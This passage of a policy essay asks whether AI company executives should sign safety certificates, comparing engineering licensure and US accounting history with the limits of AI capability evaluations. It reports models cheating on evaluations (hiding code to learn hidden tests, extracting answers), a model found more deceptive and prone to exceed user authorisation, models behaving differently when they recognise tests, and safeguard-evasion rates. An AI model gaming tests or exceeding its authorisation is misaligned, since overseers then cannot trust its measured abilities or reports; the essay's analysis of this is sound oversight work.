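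But a board can't judge competence in a field where competent people disagree about the basics. It might have to limit itself to dishonesty and gross neglect for its first few years. It could still do some good, since the Hyatt engineers lost their licences for gross negligence.

### Who can afford to refuse?

Under the engineers' rules, a chief executive couldn't seal a safety case at all. She usually sees the work when it is nearly finished, so she isn't in responsible charge of it, and she may lack the expertise to judge it. She is also the person with the most to gain from a release. (The FRONTIER Act avoids this problem by having a partner at an outside verifier sign the opinion.)

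A named technical officer inside the company would know more, but she would still work for the chief executive. Engineers face this pressure too, since their clients pay them. But a client who dismisses an engineer for refusing to seal a drawing has to find another licensed engineer, who would also risk her licence by sealing it. If an AI safety officer refuses to sign, the company can replace her with someone who is willing to sign and has no such licence to lose.

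Objections from inside AI companies sometimes stop a release. In September 2026 OpenAI scrapped the release of GPT-6.1 Astra after its researchers found that it was more deceptive than its predecessor and more inclined to go beyond what users had authorised. The decision is weaker evidence of independence, because Sam Altman, the chief executive, described it as part of the normal course of business, saying the model wouldn't have been good for users. An officer's independence matters most when customers want the dangerous model.

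Around the time OpenAI published its guidelines, it dismissed three safety researchers, including Jasmine Wang, who had co-led its work on safety cases. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, an open letter to the company's safety bodies, Korbak, Wang and Balesni wrote that their dismissal had made former colleagues afraid to speak. According to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), they allege that the company's reasons were a pretext for punishing them for being outspoken about safety or for working with outside researchers. OpenAI denies this, saying in a statement in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’* that they had broken clear policies on handling sensitive information and that it had never dismissed anyone for raising concerns.

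Outsiders can't tell from these statements who is right. A company may have good reasons to dismiss a safety researcher, such as protecting secrets about its models. But if that researcher had been signing its safety cases, the public would need to know whether she was dismissed for leaking or for refusing to sign. Missouri held a long hearing and issued findings before the Hyatt engineers lost their licences, but no comparable body would hear an AI safety officer's case.

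A legislature could give the officer some protection by requiring the company to tell a regulator whenever she refuses to sign or leaves during a review, and to let her give her own account. It would also have to give her the power to stop a run or a release, or she would have the kind of responsibility without authority that NSPE tells engineers to avoid. The chief executive could then certify from personal knowledge that the officer had the staff and access she asked for, and that nobody overruled or replaced her to get the signature.

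## Did accounting have settled standards before executives had to certify?

In July 2002, Congress required executives to certify their companies' accounts. By then, American accountants had been writing accounting and auditing rules for more than 60 years and had had an internal control framework for ten. That order seems to favour waiting for AI safety standards to develop before requiring executives to certify against them.

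But Congress had already made company officers personally answerable for accounts in 1933, when general accounting rules barely existed. The certifications executives signed in 2002 also covered controls, and some of the most useful guidance on controls came five years later.

### Liable in 1933, with hardly any rules

Under the Securities Act of 1933, a company that wants to sell shares to the public must file a registration statement. Its chief executive, finance chief, chief accounting officer and most of its directors must sign it. If the statement contains a material falsehood, people who bought the shares can sue each signer. A signer can avoid liability by showing that he investigated reasonably and had good grounds to believe what he signed. Anyone who wilfully makes a material false statement in it commits a crime. The Securities Exchange Act of 1934 created the SEC and made listed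 companies file regular reports.

The executives who signed had few standards to check their accounts against. According to the Management And Accounting Web, the Interstate Commerce Commission had tried early in the twentieth century to set up uniform accounts for railroads. Nobody had done this for companies in general, so two honest manufacturers with the same trading results for a year could report quite different profits.

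The SEC had the power to write accounting rules itself. Instead, it announced in 1938 that it would presume accounts misleading if they followed principles without "substantial authoritative support". That gave the American Institute of Accountants, the profession's main national body, a good reason to provide that support. Its Committee on Accounting Procedure began publishing bulletins on accounting principles in 1939.

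Advocates of certifying now need a case in which usable standards followed liability, and this is the closest one in finance. Officers were liable for six years before the first bulletin. But accountants also knew that the SEC could write the rules if they didn't, and that threat may have mattered more than the fear of lawsuits. An AI law that relied only on executives' fear of liability would lack that threat.

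Outsiders could also already check much of what Congress was asking officers to vouch for. The 1933 act required an independent accountant to certify the financial statements, and the country had plenty of accountants. New York had licensed them since 1896, and by the mid-1920s every state did. They disagreed about how to value a factory, but any of them could compare an invoice with a ledger. An outsider today can check an AI company's test logs in the same way, but not its claim that a model lacks a dangerous ability.

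### McKesson & Robbins and the first auditing standards

In December 1938 investigators discovered that the president of McKesson & Robbins, a large drug company, was a convicted swindler living under a false name. About $19 million of the roughly $87 million in assets on the company's books did not exist, including drugs in warehouses that held none and debts from customers who owed nothing.

Price Waterhouse had audited the company for years. Its staff had examined paperwork that the swindler and his brothers had forged, but they hadn't gone to look at the drugs or written to the customers. Auditors at the time didn't usually do either. In 1939 the accountants' institute told its members to do both.

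In 1941 the SEC began requiring auditors to state whether they had followed "generally accepted auditing standards", but the profession hadn't yet written down any general standards under that name, and its members didn't approve a set until 1948. The requirement probably helped to get the standards written, which is a reason to have executives certify AI safety now rather than wait for settled standards.

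It helped that the fraud had made the missing test obvious. An auditor can check whether a warehouse contains drugs by inspecting it. The breach of Hugging Face also pointed AI companies to a fairly simple test of their barriers, but no incident has yet pointed to an equally simple test of whether a model can help someone make a pathogen.

### Three attempts at a standard-setter

The Committee on Accounting Procedure lasted 20 years. Zeff (2001), in *Work of the Special Committee on Research Program*, describes growing criticism that it couldn't agree on the hardest problems, such as how to account for changing prices and for mergers. According to the SEC Historical Society's *The Richard C. Adkerson Gallery on the SEC Role in Accounting Standards*, critics also complained that it had failed to reduce the number of alternative methods companies could use. A special committee reported in 1958,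 and the Accounting Principles Board took over the following year.

The new board soon ran into trouble over a tax credit that Congress created in 1962 for companies that bought equipment. On a $1 million machine, a 7% credit was worth $70,000. The board ruled that a company should spread the benefit over the machine's life, so the credit on a machine that lasted ten years would add $7,000 a year to profit. Many companies preferred to report the whole $70,000 at once. The SEC decided to accept either method, and in 1964 the board gave in. Two officers whose companies bought identical machines could then truthfully sign for first-year profits that differed by $63,000.

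The Financial Accounting Standards Board (FASB) replaced the Accounting Principles Board in 1973 and still writes the rules. The hope, according to the SEC Historical Society, was that a private standard-setter would finally "get it right". Congress had acted in 1933, 40 years before accounting had a standard-setter that lasted.

Accountants also wrote rules for decades without agreeing on what accounts were for. Zeff (1999), in *The Evolution of the Conceptual Framework for Business Enterprises*, traces American attempts to develop a general theory from a 1940 monograph, through studies and committee reports in the 1960s and 1973, to FASB's six concepts statements. Accountants could write a usable rule about when to record a sale without such a theory. AI companies may likewise be able to agree on how to record and report a test well before anyone has a satisfactory theory of safety.

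In 2002 accountants still disagreed about many rules, but companies, auditors and the SEC accepted that FASB could settle disputes. Frontier AI has no body with that standing, so if two developers disagree about whether a test was adequate, neither has to accept anyone else's answer.

### From a definition of control to a framework

The history of internal control is shorter and less orderly. Auditors became interested in companies' controls when they began checking samples of transactions instead of every one. The SEC wrote this practice into its rules in 1941. In 1949 the accountants' institute published an early definition of internal control, which covered everything from protecting assets to promoting efficiency. Auditors found that too broad, so later definitions separated accounting controls from administrative ones. The profession dropped the distinction in 1988. The SEC later wrote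 that "rapidly changing terminology" had been one obstacle to a shared understanding of the subject.

Congress didn't wait for that understanding. In 1973 the Watergate special prosecutor's work led the SEC to companies that had made illegal political contributions, and the commission went on to find undisclosed and questionable payments at many more. Congress responded with the Foreign Corrupt Practices Act of 1977, which requires public companies to keep accurate books and maintain a system of accounting controls. The controls must give reasonable assurance of four things:

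- Staff carry out transactions as management has authorised.
- They record transactions well enough to prepare proper accounts and keep track of assets.
- Only authorised people have access to assets.
- Someone compares the records with the actual assets at reasonable intervals and deals with any differences.

Congress took this list from an existing auditing standard, so it could create a legal duty quickly using criteria that auditors had already tried out. Lawmakers working on AI mostly have no such criteria to copy.

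The 1977 act required companies to have controls, but it didn't make executives report on them. The SEC proposed such a report in 1979 but withdrew the proposal the next year, preferring to let companies report voluntarily. Congress didn't require the report from public companies in general until more than two decades later. Advocates of certifying now could fairly cite this as a case of waiting too long, since Congress acted only after Enron and WorldCom collapsed.

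In 1985 five accounting and finance bodies sponsored a private commission on fraudulent financial reporting, usually called the Treadway Commission. Its 1987 report recommended that the sponsors combine the competing ideas of internal control into a common reference point. The sponsors published the result, the COSO framework, in 1992.

COSO's five components are easiest to understand with the machine maker that booked $60 million of sales before the machines had arrived:

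| Component | What it would mean at the machine maker |
|---|---|
| Control environment | Senior managers make it clear that nobody will earn a bonus by booking a sale early |
| Risk assessment | Someone notices that the temptation is greatest in the last week of December |
| Control activities | Staff may not record a sale without a carrier's receipt |
| Information and communication | The receipt reaches the accounts department before the books close |
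| Monitoring | An internal auditor checks in February whether staff followed the rule |

The framework gives managers and auditors the same list of places to look, but it doesn't prescribe the carrier's receipt. They still have to judge whether what they find is good enough.

COSO soon had to amend the framework because the General Accounting Office, a congressional watchdog, and others worried that reports based on it would include too little about protecting assets. COSO issued an addendum in 1994 and added material on financial derivatives in 1996. In 1995, the accountants' institute adopted COSO's definition in its own auditing standards. When Congress acted in 2002, the framework had been in use for several years and had been significantly amended at least once. The Center for Audit Quality (2019) notes a further update in 2013.

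### Banks went first

Large banks were already reporting on their controls under the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation Improvement Act of 1991. Congress passed it a few months before COSO published its framework, but regulators didn't issue the detailed rules until 1993. The rules applied to insured banks with at least $500 million in assets.

Each year a bank's managers had to assess its controls over financial reporting and its compliance with certain laws on dividends and loans to insiders. An independent accountant then had to examine and attest to what they said about the controls. These requirements were very close to section 404 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, though bank managers didn't have to name the framework they had used.

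Auditors already had a standard for this work in 2002. According to the SEC, they used SSAE No. 10 for banks and for other companies that volunteered. Congress was extending to all public companies a practice that banks had followed for nearly a decade. A similar trial run would be hard to arrange for frontier AI, because the half-dozen or so companies in it would make up most of the industry.

### A "suitable, recognized control framework"

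The SEC's 2003 rule requires managers to name in their reports a "suitable, recognized control framework" from a body that has followed due process, including wide distribution of the framework for public comment.

A framework that a company writes for itself does not count as "recognized." That would rule out every frontier AI framework in use today, however good its contents, because each developer wrote its own.

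The SEC also defined "effective" fairly precisely. If managers find even one material weakness, they may not call the controls effective, and they must disclose the weakness. They can't simply write that they know of nothing wrong instead of saying whether the controls are effective. They must keep evidence of how the controls work and how managers tested them, and the commission warned that merely asking staff would generally not be enough.

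### Signing before the guidance

The first executives to sign section 302 certificates had to vouch for "internal controls" before the SEC had defined the term. The requirement took effect on 29 August 2002, and FindLaw describes uncertainty from then on about what managers were responsible for. The definition came in June 2003.

The SEC then let officers leave certain references to internal control over financial reporting out of their certificates until their company's first report on its controls was due, though they still had to sign the rest. The commission later extended the deadline for that report, so large companies first had to include one for financial years ending on or after 15 November 2004.

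Auditors needed new rules as well. The PCAOB initially adopted the profession's existing standards as a stopgap. The SEC approved the PCAOB's own standard for auditing controls, Auditing Standard No. 2, in June 2004, five months before the first deadline.

Assessing internal controls proved expensive. After Intel complained that an earlier estimate was too low by a factor of at least 100, the SEC had estimated that managers' work would cost an average of $91,000 per company each year, excluding the auditor's fee. Companies later told the SEC that the auditors' standard was largely driving managers' assessments because the commission had given managers so little detailed guidance. The SEC issued its interpretive guidance for managers on 20 June 2007 (*Amendments to Rules Regarding Management's Report on Internal Control Over Financial Reporting*, 2007). By then, executives at large companies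 had typically reported on their controls three times.

In July 2007 the PCAOB replaced Auditing Standard No. 2 with No. 5. In a release that June, it said it wanted to drop procedures that were "unnecessary to an effective audit". Auditors no longer had to evaluate managers' process for reaching their conclusions, according to the SEC (2007). They could draw on what they had learned in earlier years, and they could choose which of a company's sites to test based on risk instead of trying to cover enough of them. The SEC expected the change to make financial reports more accurate and reduce unnecessary costs, especially for smaller companies.

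Even the definition of a material weakness changed. In 2003 it was a flaw that left the risk of an undetected material error above "a relatively low level". No. 2 defined it as a flaw that created "more than a remote likelihood" of such an error, and No. 5 changed the threshold to "a reasonable possibility". An executive who found a borderline flaw could have had reason to reconsider twice in four years whether it was a material weakness, even if nothing had changed at her company.

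This gives some encouragement to people who favour certifying now. The rules for checking executives' certifications were poor when executives began signing, and regulators improved them within five years, partly because thousands of companies complained about the cost. But at every stage the regulators were revising something that already existed. An auditor who disliked Auditing Standard No. 2 in 2005 could still use the COSO framework to test whether staff had kept the carrier's receipts.

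### Enron and the 3% test

Settled rules also failed to prevent the scandal that led to the 2002 act. Enron, an energy company, filed for bankruptcy in December 2001, less than a month after it announced that its accounts since 1997 were wrong. *Report of Investigation* (Powers, Troubh and Winokur, 2002) presents the findings of three Enron directors whom the board asked to investigate.

Many of the deals involved special-purpose entities, which are separate legal vehicles that a company sets up for a limited task, such as owning a building or holding an investment. A company could leave such a vehicle's debts out of its own accounts if an independent owner controlled the vehicle, invested money equal to at least 3% of the vehicle's assets, and kept that money at risk throughout.

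Suppose a vehicle has $100 million of assets. If an outsider invests $3 million and controls it, the vehicle can borrow the other $97 million and the company that set it up reports none of the debt. If the outsider invests only $2.9 million, the company has to report all the debt. This rule gives people a strong reason to find another $100,000 of outside investment or to fake it.

The 3% figure was less settled than it sounds, because SEC staff had set it as a minimum and held that the right amount depended on the circumstances. The condition about control was a matter of judgement, and the accounting literature offered "only limited guidance" on when a company should include a vehicle in its accounts.

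In 1997 Enron wanted to buy a pension fund's share of a joint investment partnership without bringing the partnership's debts into its own accounts. It helped set up a vehicle called Chewco, run by an Enron employee, Michael Kopper, to buy the share. Chewco's capital came from three places:

- $240 million in a bank loan from Barclays, which Enron guaranteed
- $132 million in an advance from the partnership itself
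- $11.5 million described as equity, which was almost exactly 3% of the total

Nearly all of the $11.5 million also came from Barclays, through two other companies. The parties drafted the papers so that the bank could call the money a loan while Enron called it equity. According to Powers and colleagues, such drafting was not unusual at the time, so a good deal of ordinary business already involved disguising loans as equity to pass the test.

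But Barclays insisted on security, and the companies that had received its money pledged $6.6 million in cash to the bank, so that part of the "equity" was no longer at risk. Even if the rest counted, only about $4.9 million remained, or 1.3% of Chewco's capital, far less than the test required.

Enron broke precise accounting rules in Chewco's case. The head of Arthur Andersen, Enron's auditor, thought that Enron had withheld critical information about Chewco from his staff, according to Hart Energy. A smaller vehicle also failed the 3% test, and he admitted that Andersen's professional judgement had been wrong in that case. In another deal, Enron booked a sale of assets to the bank Merrill Lynch just before the end of its financial year. A report by the U.S. Senate says Enron had secretly promised to arrange a resale within six months and guaranteed the bank a 15% return, so the deal was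 not a sale under the accounting rules.

Other deals came closer to exploiting the rules. In 2000 Enron set up vehicles called the Raptors, which promised to cover its losses if certain investments fell in value. An outside partnership run by Enron's own finance chief, Andrew Fastow, put in the required equity. The Raptors would pay Enron mainly out of Enron's own shares, so Enron was in effect insuring itself. These deals supplied more than 80% of its reported pre-tax earnings in the second half of 2000. Powers and colleagues thought the accounting was improper, but to explain why, they had to look past the form of the deals to their substance.

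The Chewco rule at least made it possible to prove that the accounts were false. When Enron and Andersen looked closely in the autumn of 2001, they concluded within weeks that Chewco didn't qualify. Correcting the error cut Enron's reported 1997 profit of $105 million by $28 million and added $711 million to that year's debt. Proving that the accounting for the Raptors was wrong took a longer argument. A numerical threshold in an AI certificate would probably also make disputes easier to settle, though a developer could do what Enron did and arrange the test so that the result meets the threshold.

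Enron's officers already had to sign its annual reports, and the company had detailed accounting rules to follow, a regulator and a licensed auditor, Arthur Andersen. Andersen earned $5.7 million for advising on the Chewco deal and Fastow's partnerships, on top of its audit fees. Andersen's independence needed attention at least as much as FASB's accounting rules did.

FASB rewrote the rule anyway in January 2003, five months after executives began signing the new certificates. It stopped treating 3% as enough and required companies to consider who would bear a vehicle's losses.

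### What existed in July 2002

| Element | When it existed | Before or after the act | What was still open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accounting rules | First bulletins in 1939, FASB from 1973 | Before | Special-purpose entities, which FASB dealt with in 2003 |
| Rules for auditing accounts | First procedures in 1939, general standards in 1948 | Before | The PCAOB took over from the profession in 2003 |
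| Rules for auditing controls | SSAE No. 10 in 2001, Auditing Standard No. 2 in 2004, No. 5 in 2007 | Both | How much testing was enough |
| Control framework | COSO in 1992 | Before | The SEC recognised it in 2003 and issued guidance for managers in 2007 |
| Licensed profession | New York in 1896, every state by the mid-1920s | Before | Whether auditors were independent enough of their clients |
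| Enforcement record | SEC from 1934, books and controls from 1977 | Before | How prosecutors would use the new certificates |

Executives could look up a long record of enforcement against other companies, including recent cases. In June 2002, eight weeks before the act, the SEC stated in an order against Microsoft that a company's books and records include memoranda and internal reports as well as ledgers.

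On the narrow question of timing, the case for waiting until standards are settled is stronger. When the Sarbanes-Oxley Act passed in July 2002, executives already had nearly everything they needed to understand what they were signing. The parts that came later mostly covered how to check controls, and earlier versions of those already existed. People who cite the Act as proof that certification can come before standards have the order largely backwards.

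The years after 1933 are better evidence for requiring certification now, but not for having executives certify that a model is safe. Officers then became liable for claims that accountants could already check in part, and a regulator had the power to write the missing rules. An AI executive who certified her company's tests, incidents and compliance with its framework would be in much the same position if the law also gave an agency the SEC's power to write missing rules.

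In 2003 the SEC let officers leave references to internal control out of their certificates until the rules for that claim applied, while they certified everything else. A legislature could similarly make AI executives certify records and process now, and add each harder claim only after a recognised body had published criteria for it. The legislature would also need to set that body a deadline, because accountants took 43 years to get from a definition of internal control to a framework.

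## How much can AI evaluations support a signed claim?

In 1933 company officers became liable for accounts that outsiders could already partly check. An AI executive who signed a claim about a model's abilities would rely on capability evaluations, which test what it can do, usually in a dangerous field such as cyberattack or biology.

Suppose a developer wants to know whether its new model could help a beginner make a dangerous virus. Since it can't ask beginners to try, its staff choose safer tasks that need similar skills, try to get the model to perform as well as it can, score the results, and infer from the scores what the model would do for real users. A mistake at any step can make the conclusion wrong, even if everyone reports the results honestly.

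### Faulty questions

Good tasks are hard to write even for ordinary programming, where nothing has to stay secret. SWE-bench Pro is a set of programming problems from the histories of real software projects. A model solves a problem if its code passes tests that it can't see. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) recommended this set as a replacement for an older one whose problems had leaked into models' training data.

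By July OpenAI had withdrawn that advice. Its paper *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes the audit behind the change. An automated filter flagged 286 of the 731 public problems as suspect. AI agents investigated those, and a researcher reviewed their findings and judged 200 problems broken, or 27.4% of the set. Experienced software engineers, with five assigned to each problem, judged 249 broken, or 34.1%. Some hidden tests required details that were missing from the instructions, so they failed correct code. Others checked so little that they passed unfinished code.

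By then the best score on the set was 80.3%. Even by the lower count of broken problems, only 72.6% of the set was sound, so the best model must have passed some of the broken ones. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis had already dropped the set because some models copied solutions from the projects' histories. Nobody checked the 445 unflagged problems as closely, so the true share of broken problems may be higher.

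OpenAI says it uses evaluation results in its decisions about safety and release. A faulty benchmark could therefore become part of the evidence for an executive's certificate even if everyone at the company acted honestly.

In biology, testers can't safely set the task they care about most. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) quotes OpenAI's descriptions of some newer tests of GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI released in November. In one, the model had to estimate how likely an experiment was to support a hypothesis, and OpenAI scored it against 21 unpublished results from seven academics. In another, it had to modify the DNA of three harmless organisms in a simulated laboratory. OpenAI presents both tests as exploratory, which seems right, since 21 results from seven people can't represent biology.

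### Bringing out the most a model can do

A model that fails with one prompt may succeed with better instructions, more computing time or the right software tools. Researchers use the term "elicitation" for the effort to find a model's best performance. Safeguards make this harder, because a model may refuse to do something it can do.

SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) shows how much a test result can depend on the exact version of a model. SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests models' abilities in biology, received several variants of GPT-6.2 Astra with the same underlying model but different safeguards. In one test, SecureBio asked for help evading the checks that DNA suppliers run on orders. An early variant, with its outer filters switched off, refused 2.1% of these requests. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI sent an updated variant that refused all of them,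 as did every variant with full production safeguards. A variant with no biological safeguards scored 69.8% on the task.

So the sentence "GPT-6.2 Astra refuses to help people evade DNA screening" was true of only some variants. Anthropic also releases one model in two configurations, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, and Fable has extra safeguards for general use, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026). A certificate would have to name the configuration as well as the model. The version without safeguards matters too, because SecureBio notes that users may get around the outer filters and that developers may switch them off for trusted customers.

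Anthropic argued in a paper of 13 November 2026 that single prompts and refusal rates may not reveal how models behave in real situations, according to Business Standard's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations*. A model might refuse a request at first and then comply as the user gradually changes the context.

Good elicitation takes time, and outside testers often get little of it. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) reports that OpenAI agreed to give SecureBio five business days with GPT-6 Astra. SecureBio got four and narrowed its assessment. According to a voluntary standard for evaluators, an independent evaluation often needs at least 20. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, which studies what AI systems can do, told NPR that outsiders often get 10 to 14 days' notice before a release. SecureBio had nearly three weeks with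 the successor model, GPT-6.2 Astra, from first access to final report, but received the updated variants only a week before the end.

A search that finds nothing in four days is weaker evidence than one that finds nothing in 20, and the developer decides how long the search lasts. An executive who certified that "independent experts found no serious danger" could make that claim easier to sign by giving the experts less time. She should at least have to state how long they had and which variants they saw.

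Evaluators also want the developer to invite them back. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, the California legislator behind both of the state's new laws on AI auditors, says in Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* that evaluators have told her they must be careful for this reason, and she asks what they avoid saying. Outsiders can't easily tell, which is a good reason for a certificate to include the evaluators' full reports rather than the company's summary.

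### One set of runs, three scores

Even with sound tasks and plenty of time, testers must decide what counts as a success, and that choice can change the result enormously.

METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June on its standard suite of software tasks. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* explains that METR gives a model more than 100 tasks that take people anything from a few minutes to a day. METR then calculates the model's 50% time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, that the model completes half the time.

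GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model that METR had tested with the same software set-up. In one task it hid code in its trial submissions to learn about the hidden tests. In another it extracted hidden source code that spelled out the expected answer. METR calculated the time horizon under three scoring rules:

| How METR counts an attempt that involved cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
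|---|---|---|
| As a failure, which is its standard rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Not at all | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As a success | More than 270 hours | None given |

The upper bound of the middle interval is more than five years of full-time work. METR doesn't regard any of the three figures as a robust measurement.

The standard rule marks cheating as a failure, which makes sense because a model that cheated hasn't done the task. But the model might have been able to do the task honestly, and then the rule understates its ability. Excluding cheating attempts avoids guessing whether the model could have done the task, but it left METR with no data for several of the most informative long tasks.

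Suppose a law required extra safeguards for any model with a time horizon above 24 hours. OpenAI's chief executive could have certified that GPT-5.6 Sol was below the limit, and a prosecutor could have used the same runs to argue that it was above. To prevent this, the law would have to specify, before the test, how to count cheating. A company that chose the rule afterwards would already know which rule would put its model below the limit.

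METR believed that GPT-5.6 Sol was not significantly beyond the best existing models at software and research tasks and couldn't fully automate AI research. It based this on other scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend in AI abilities. This was a reasonable expert judgement, but an executive who cited METR's time horizon as proof of it would be misdescribing the evidence.

OpenAI had to approve METR's report before publication. METR says it changed none of its conclusions as a result, but it warns the public not to rely on the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

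### What 300 failures prove

A safety certificate would often have to say that a model can't do something. Suppose testers give M *n* independent attempts at a task under the same conditions, and it fails every time. If its true success rate is *p*, the chance of *n* failures in a row is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The testers want the highest *p* that such a run of failures leaves reasonably possible, and they usually set the limit where the run would have had a 5% chance of happening:

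(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) ≈ −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so *p*, the 95% upper bound on the success rate, is about 3/*n*.

| Failures in a row | Upper bound on the success rate | Successes in a million attempts at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | About 10% | 100,000 |
| 300 | About 1% | 10,000 |
| 3,000 | About 0.1% | 1,000 |
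| 3 million | About 0.0001% | 1 |

Even after 300 failures with no success, M could still have a 1% success rate, so the failures are not strong evidence that it can't do the task. At that rate, someone who could make 300 attempts would have a 95% chance of succeeding at least once, and a person planning an attack may lose almost nothing from the failed attempts.

The 95% describes how reliable the method is. If M's true success rate were above 1%, 300 attempts would produce at least one success at least 95% of the time. The probability that the true rate is below 1% also depends on what the testers had reason to believe beforehand, so it may not be 95%.

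The attempts also have to be independent. Suppose the 300 attempts were really 30 attempts at each of 10 tasks, and M either can do a given task or can't. The repeats then add nothing, so the testers have only 10 independent results, and the bound rises to about 26%. (The 3/*n* rule would give 30%, because it is only accurate when *n* is fairly large.) If a report mentions "300 trials", readers also need to know how many different tasks and prompts those trials covered.

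Even a correct bound holds only for the way the testers ran the test. Suppose the task requires five correct steps and M has a 30% chance of getting each one right. Its chance of completing the task is 0.3⁵, or about 0.24%. Nearly half the time, 300 attempts would all fail, and the testers would correctly report a bound of 1%.

After the release, a user connects M to a program that lets it check its work after each step, which raises its chance of getting a step right to 80%. Its chance of completing all five is now about 33%, more than 30 times the bound. The testers made no mistake, and nobody changed the model. With more attempts on the old set-up, they would only have measured the 0.24% more precisely.

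So no number of failures can support the unqualified claim "M cannot do this". An executive could certify only that M failed those 300 times, with the tasks, tools and prompts listed in an annex. The annex should also give the bound and state its assumption that nobody will use M more skilfully than the testers did.

### A trial with no significant difference

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) directly tested whether AI helps beginners in a laboratory. The 153 participants, mostly undergraduates, had no more than two weeks' experience of the relevant laboratory work. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, they worked alone on five tasks that together modelled how to make a virus from its genetic sequence. Some participants, chosen at random, could use the internet and the leading AI models of the time, with safety filters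 off. The others had only the internet.

Three of the tasks (growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus) formed the core of the process. Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed all three, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The difference was far from statistically significant, and an executive might mistakenly certify on that basis that a controlled trial had shown AI to be no help to beginners.

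She would be wrong, because far fewer people completed the core tasks than the researchers had planned for, so the trial could easily have missed a real effect. They had assumed that 18.8% of people without AI and 40.4% of people with it would complete the tasks. Hong and colleagues calculate that if AI had doubled the odds of success, a trial like theirs would have had only about a 36% chance of detecting the effect. A non-significant result is compatible with no effect, but in a trial this small it may also be compatible with quite a large one.

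Other results suggest that AI did help somewhat. In the cell-growing task, 68.8% of people with AI succeeded, compared with 55.3% of those without it. The researchers also divided four of the tasks into 22 steps, and for 21 of them, a larger share of the AI group completed the step. After the trial, they combined the results in a statistical model and estimated that AI makes a beginner 1.42 times as likely to succeed at a typical task of this kind, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62.

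If 50 in every 1,000 beginners would complete such a task without AI, the central estimate is that about 71 would complete it with AI, with an interval from 37 to 131. That range is too wide to support a claim of no uplift (the extra success that a model gives its users), but its upper end makes a tenfold improvement look unlikely, at least for these beginners and these models.

If a certificate had limited uplift to 10 percentage points, whether an executive could sign it would have depended on the task. The AI group did 1.4 points worse on the three core tasks together, which is within the limit, but 13.5 points better at growing cells, which is over it. A threshold in percentage points is also easy to meet when hardly anyone succeeds without AI. A model that raised the share of beginners who succeeded from 5% to 14% would still pass, even though nearly three times as many would succeed.

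It is hard to know which way to adjust the trial's results for the real world. Participants had a fully equipped laboratory and worked on separate tasks, so they skipped much of what a real attacker would have to do. But they had only four hours' training in using AI, and 40% of the AI group never showed a model a picture of their work. Hong and colleagues say their results may not be a suitable estimate of the worst case. AI models have also improved a good deal since mid-2025.

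Written tests of biological knowledge suggest greater danger. GPT-6.2 Astra scored about 61% on a set of difficult virology questions, compared with SecureBio's expert baseline of 21.6%. But someone who gets expert answers may still contaminate the cells, and both groups in the laboratory trial rated YouTube more helpful than any single AI model. Hong and colleagues, citing the International AI Safety Report 2026 among other sources, say too little research has examined whether high benchmark scores lead to better results in physical laboratories.

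Evaluators see the same problem in other fields. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how people might lose control of AI, told NPR that it is hard to make sure results mean much outside the settings in which researchers tested the model. Anka Reuel, who studies AI evaluation at Stanford University, thinks the problem grows as testers move from single models to systems of several agents, because more things can affect the result. "It's a mess," she said. Models also sometimes recognise that they are being tested, and may then behave differently.

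### One success is enough

Evaluations are much better at showing that a model can do something than that it can't. One genuine success is enough to show that the model can do it under the test's conditions, even if many earlier attempts failed.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, spent five months building a simulated company network called Zero Energy. According to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*, AISI predicted that no model released in 2026 would take it over. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts. Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs it finished, and that the older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded.

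The same arithmetic applies to successes. With 12 successes out of 12, the 95% lower bound on the success rate is about 78%. Better elicitation after the test can undermine a bound based on failures, but not this one, because the model has already done the task. AISI said its results showed only the models' minimum abilities.

An officer would still have to word the claim carefully. AISI had set up the network wrongly, so both models began with more access to internal systems than intended, though without any passwords. She could sign that GPT-6.2 Astra took over a simulated network from a starting point inside it. The 12 runs don't show that it could have got in from outside, or that a security team would have failed to notice it. She would also need to check that any success was real, since METR found that GPT-5.6 Sol had extracted the answers.

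Some narrow tests also give results that researchers can repeat and compare. Gray Swan, an AI safety company, runs the same benchmarks on each new model and publishes the results and methods in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*. One benchmark measures how often AI agents cheat at ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. According to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*, the rate was 0.8% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. Another tester who ran the same scenarios might get slightly different figures, but would be very unlikely to find that Astra cheated more often than Flash.

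A repeatable number can still mislead someone who thinks it measures more than it does. Gray Swan puts the chance that a single attempt breaks GPT-6.2 Astra's safeguards against chemical misuse at 1.4%. If repeated attempts were independent, 50 attempts would have about a 51% chance of breaking the safeguards at least once. An executive could honestly certify the 1.4% figure if she didn't present it as the chance that a determined person would get through.

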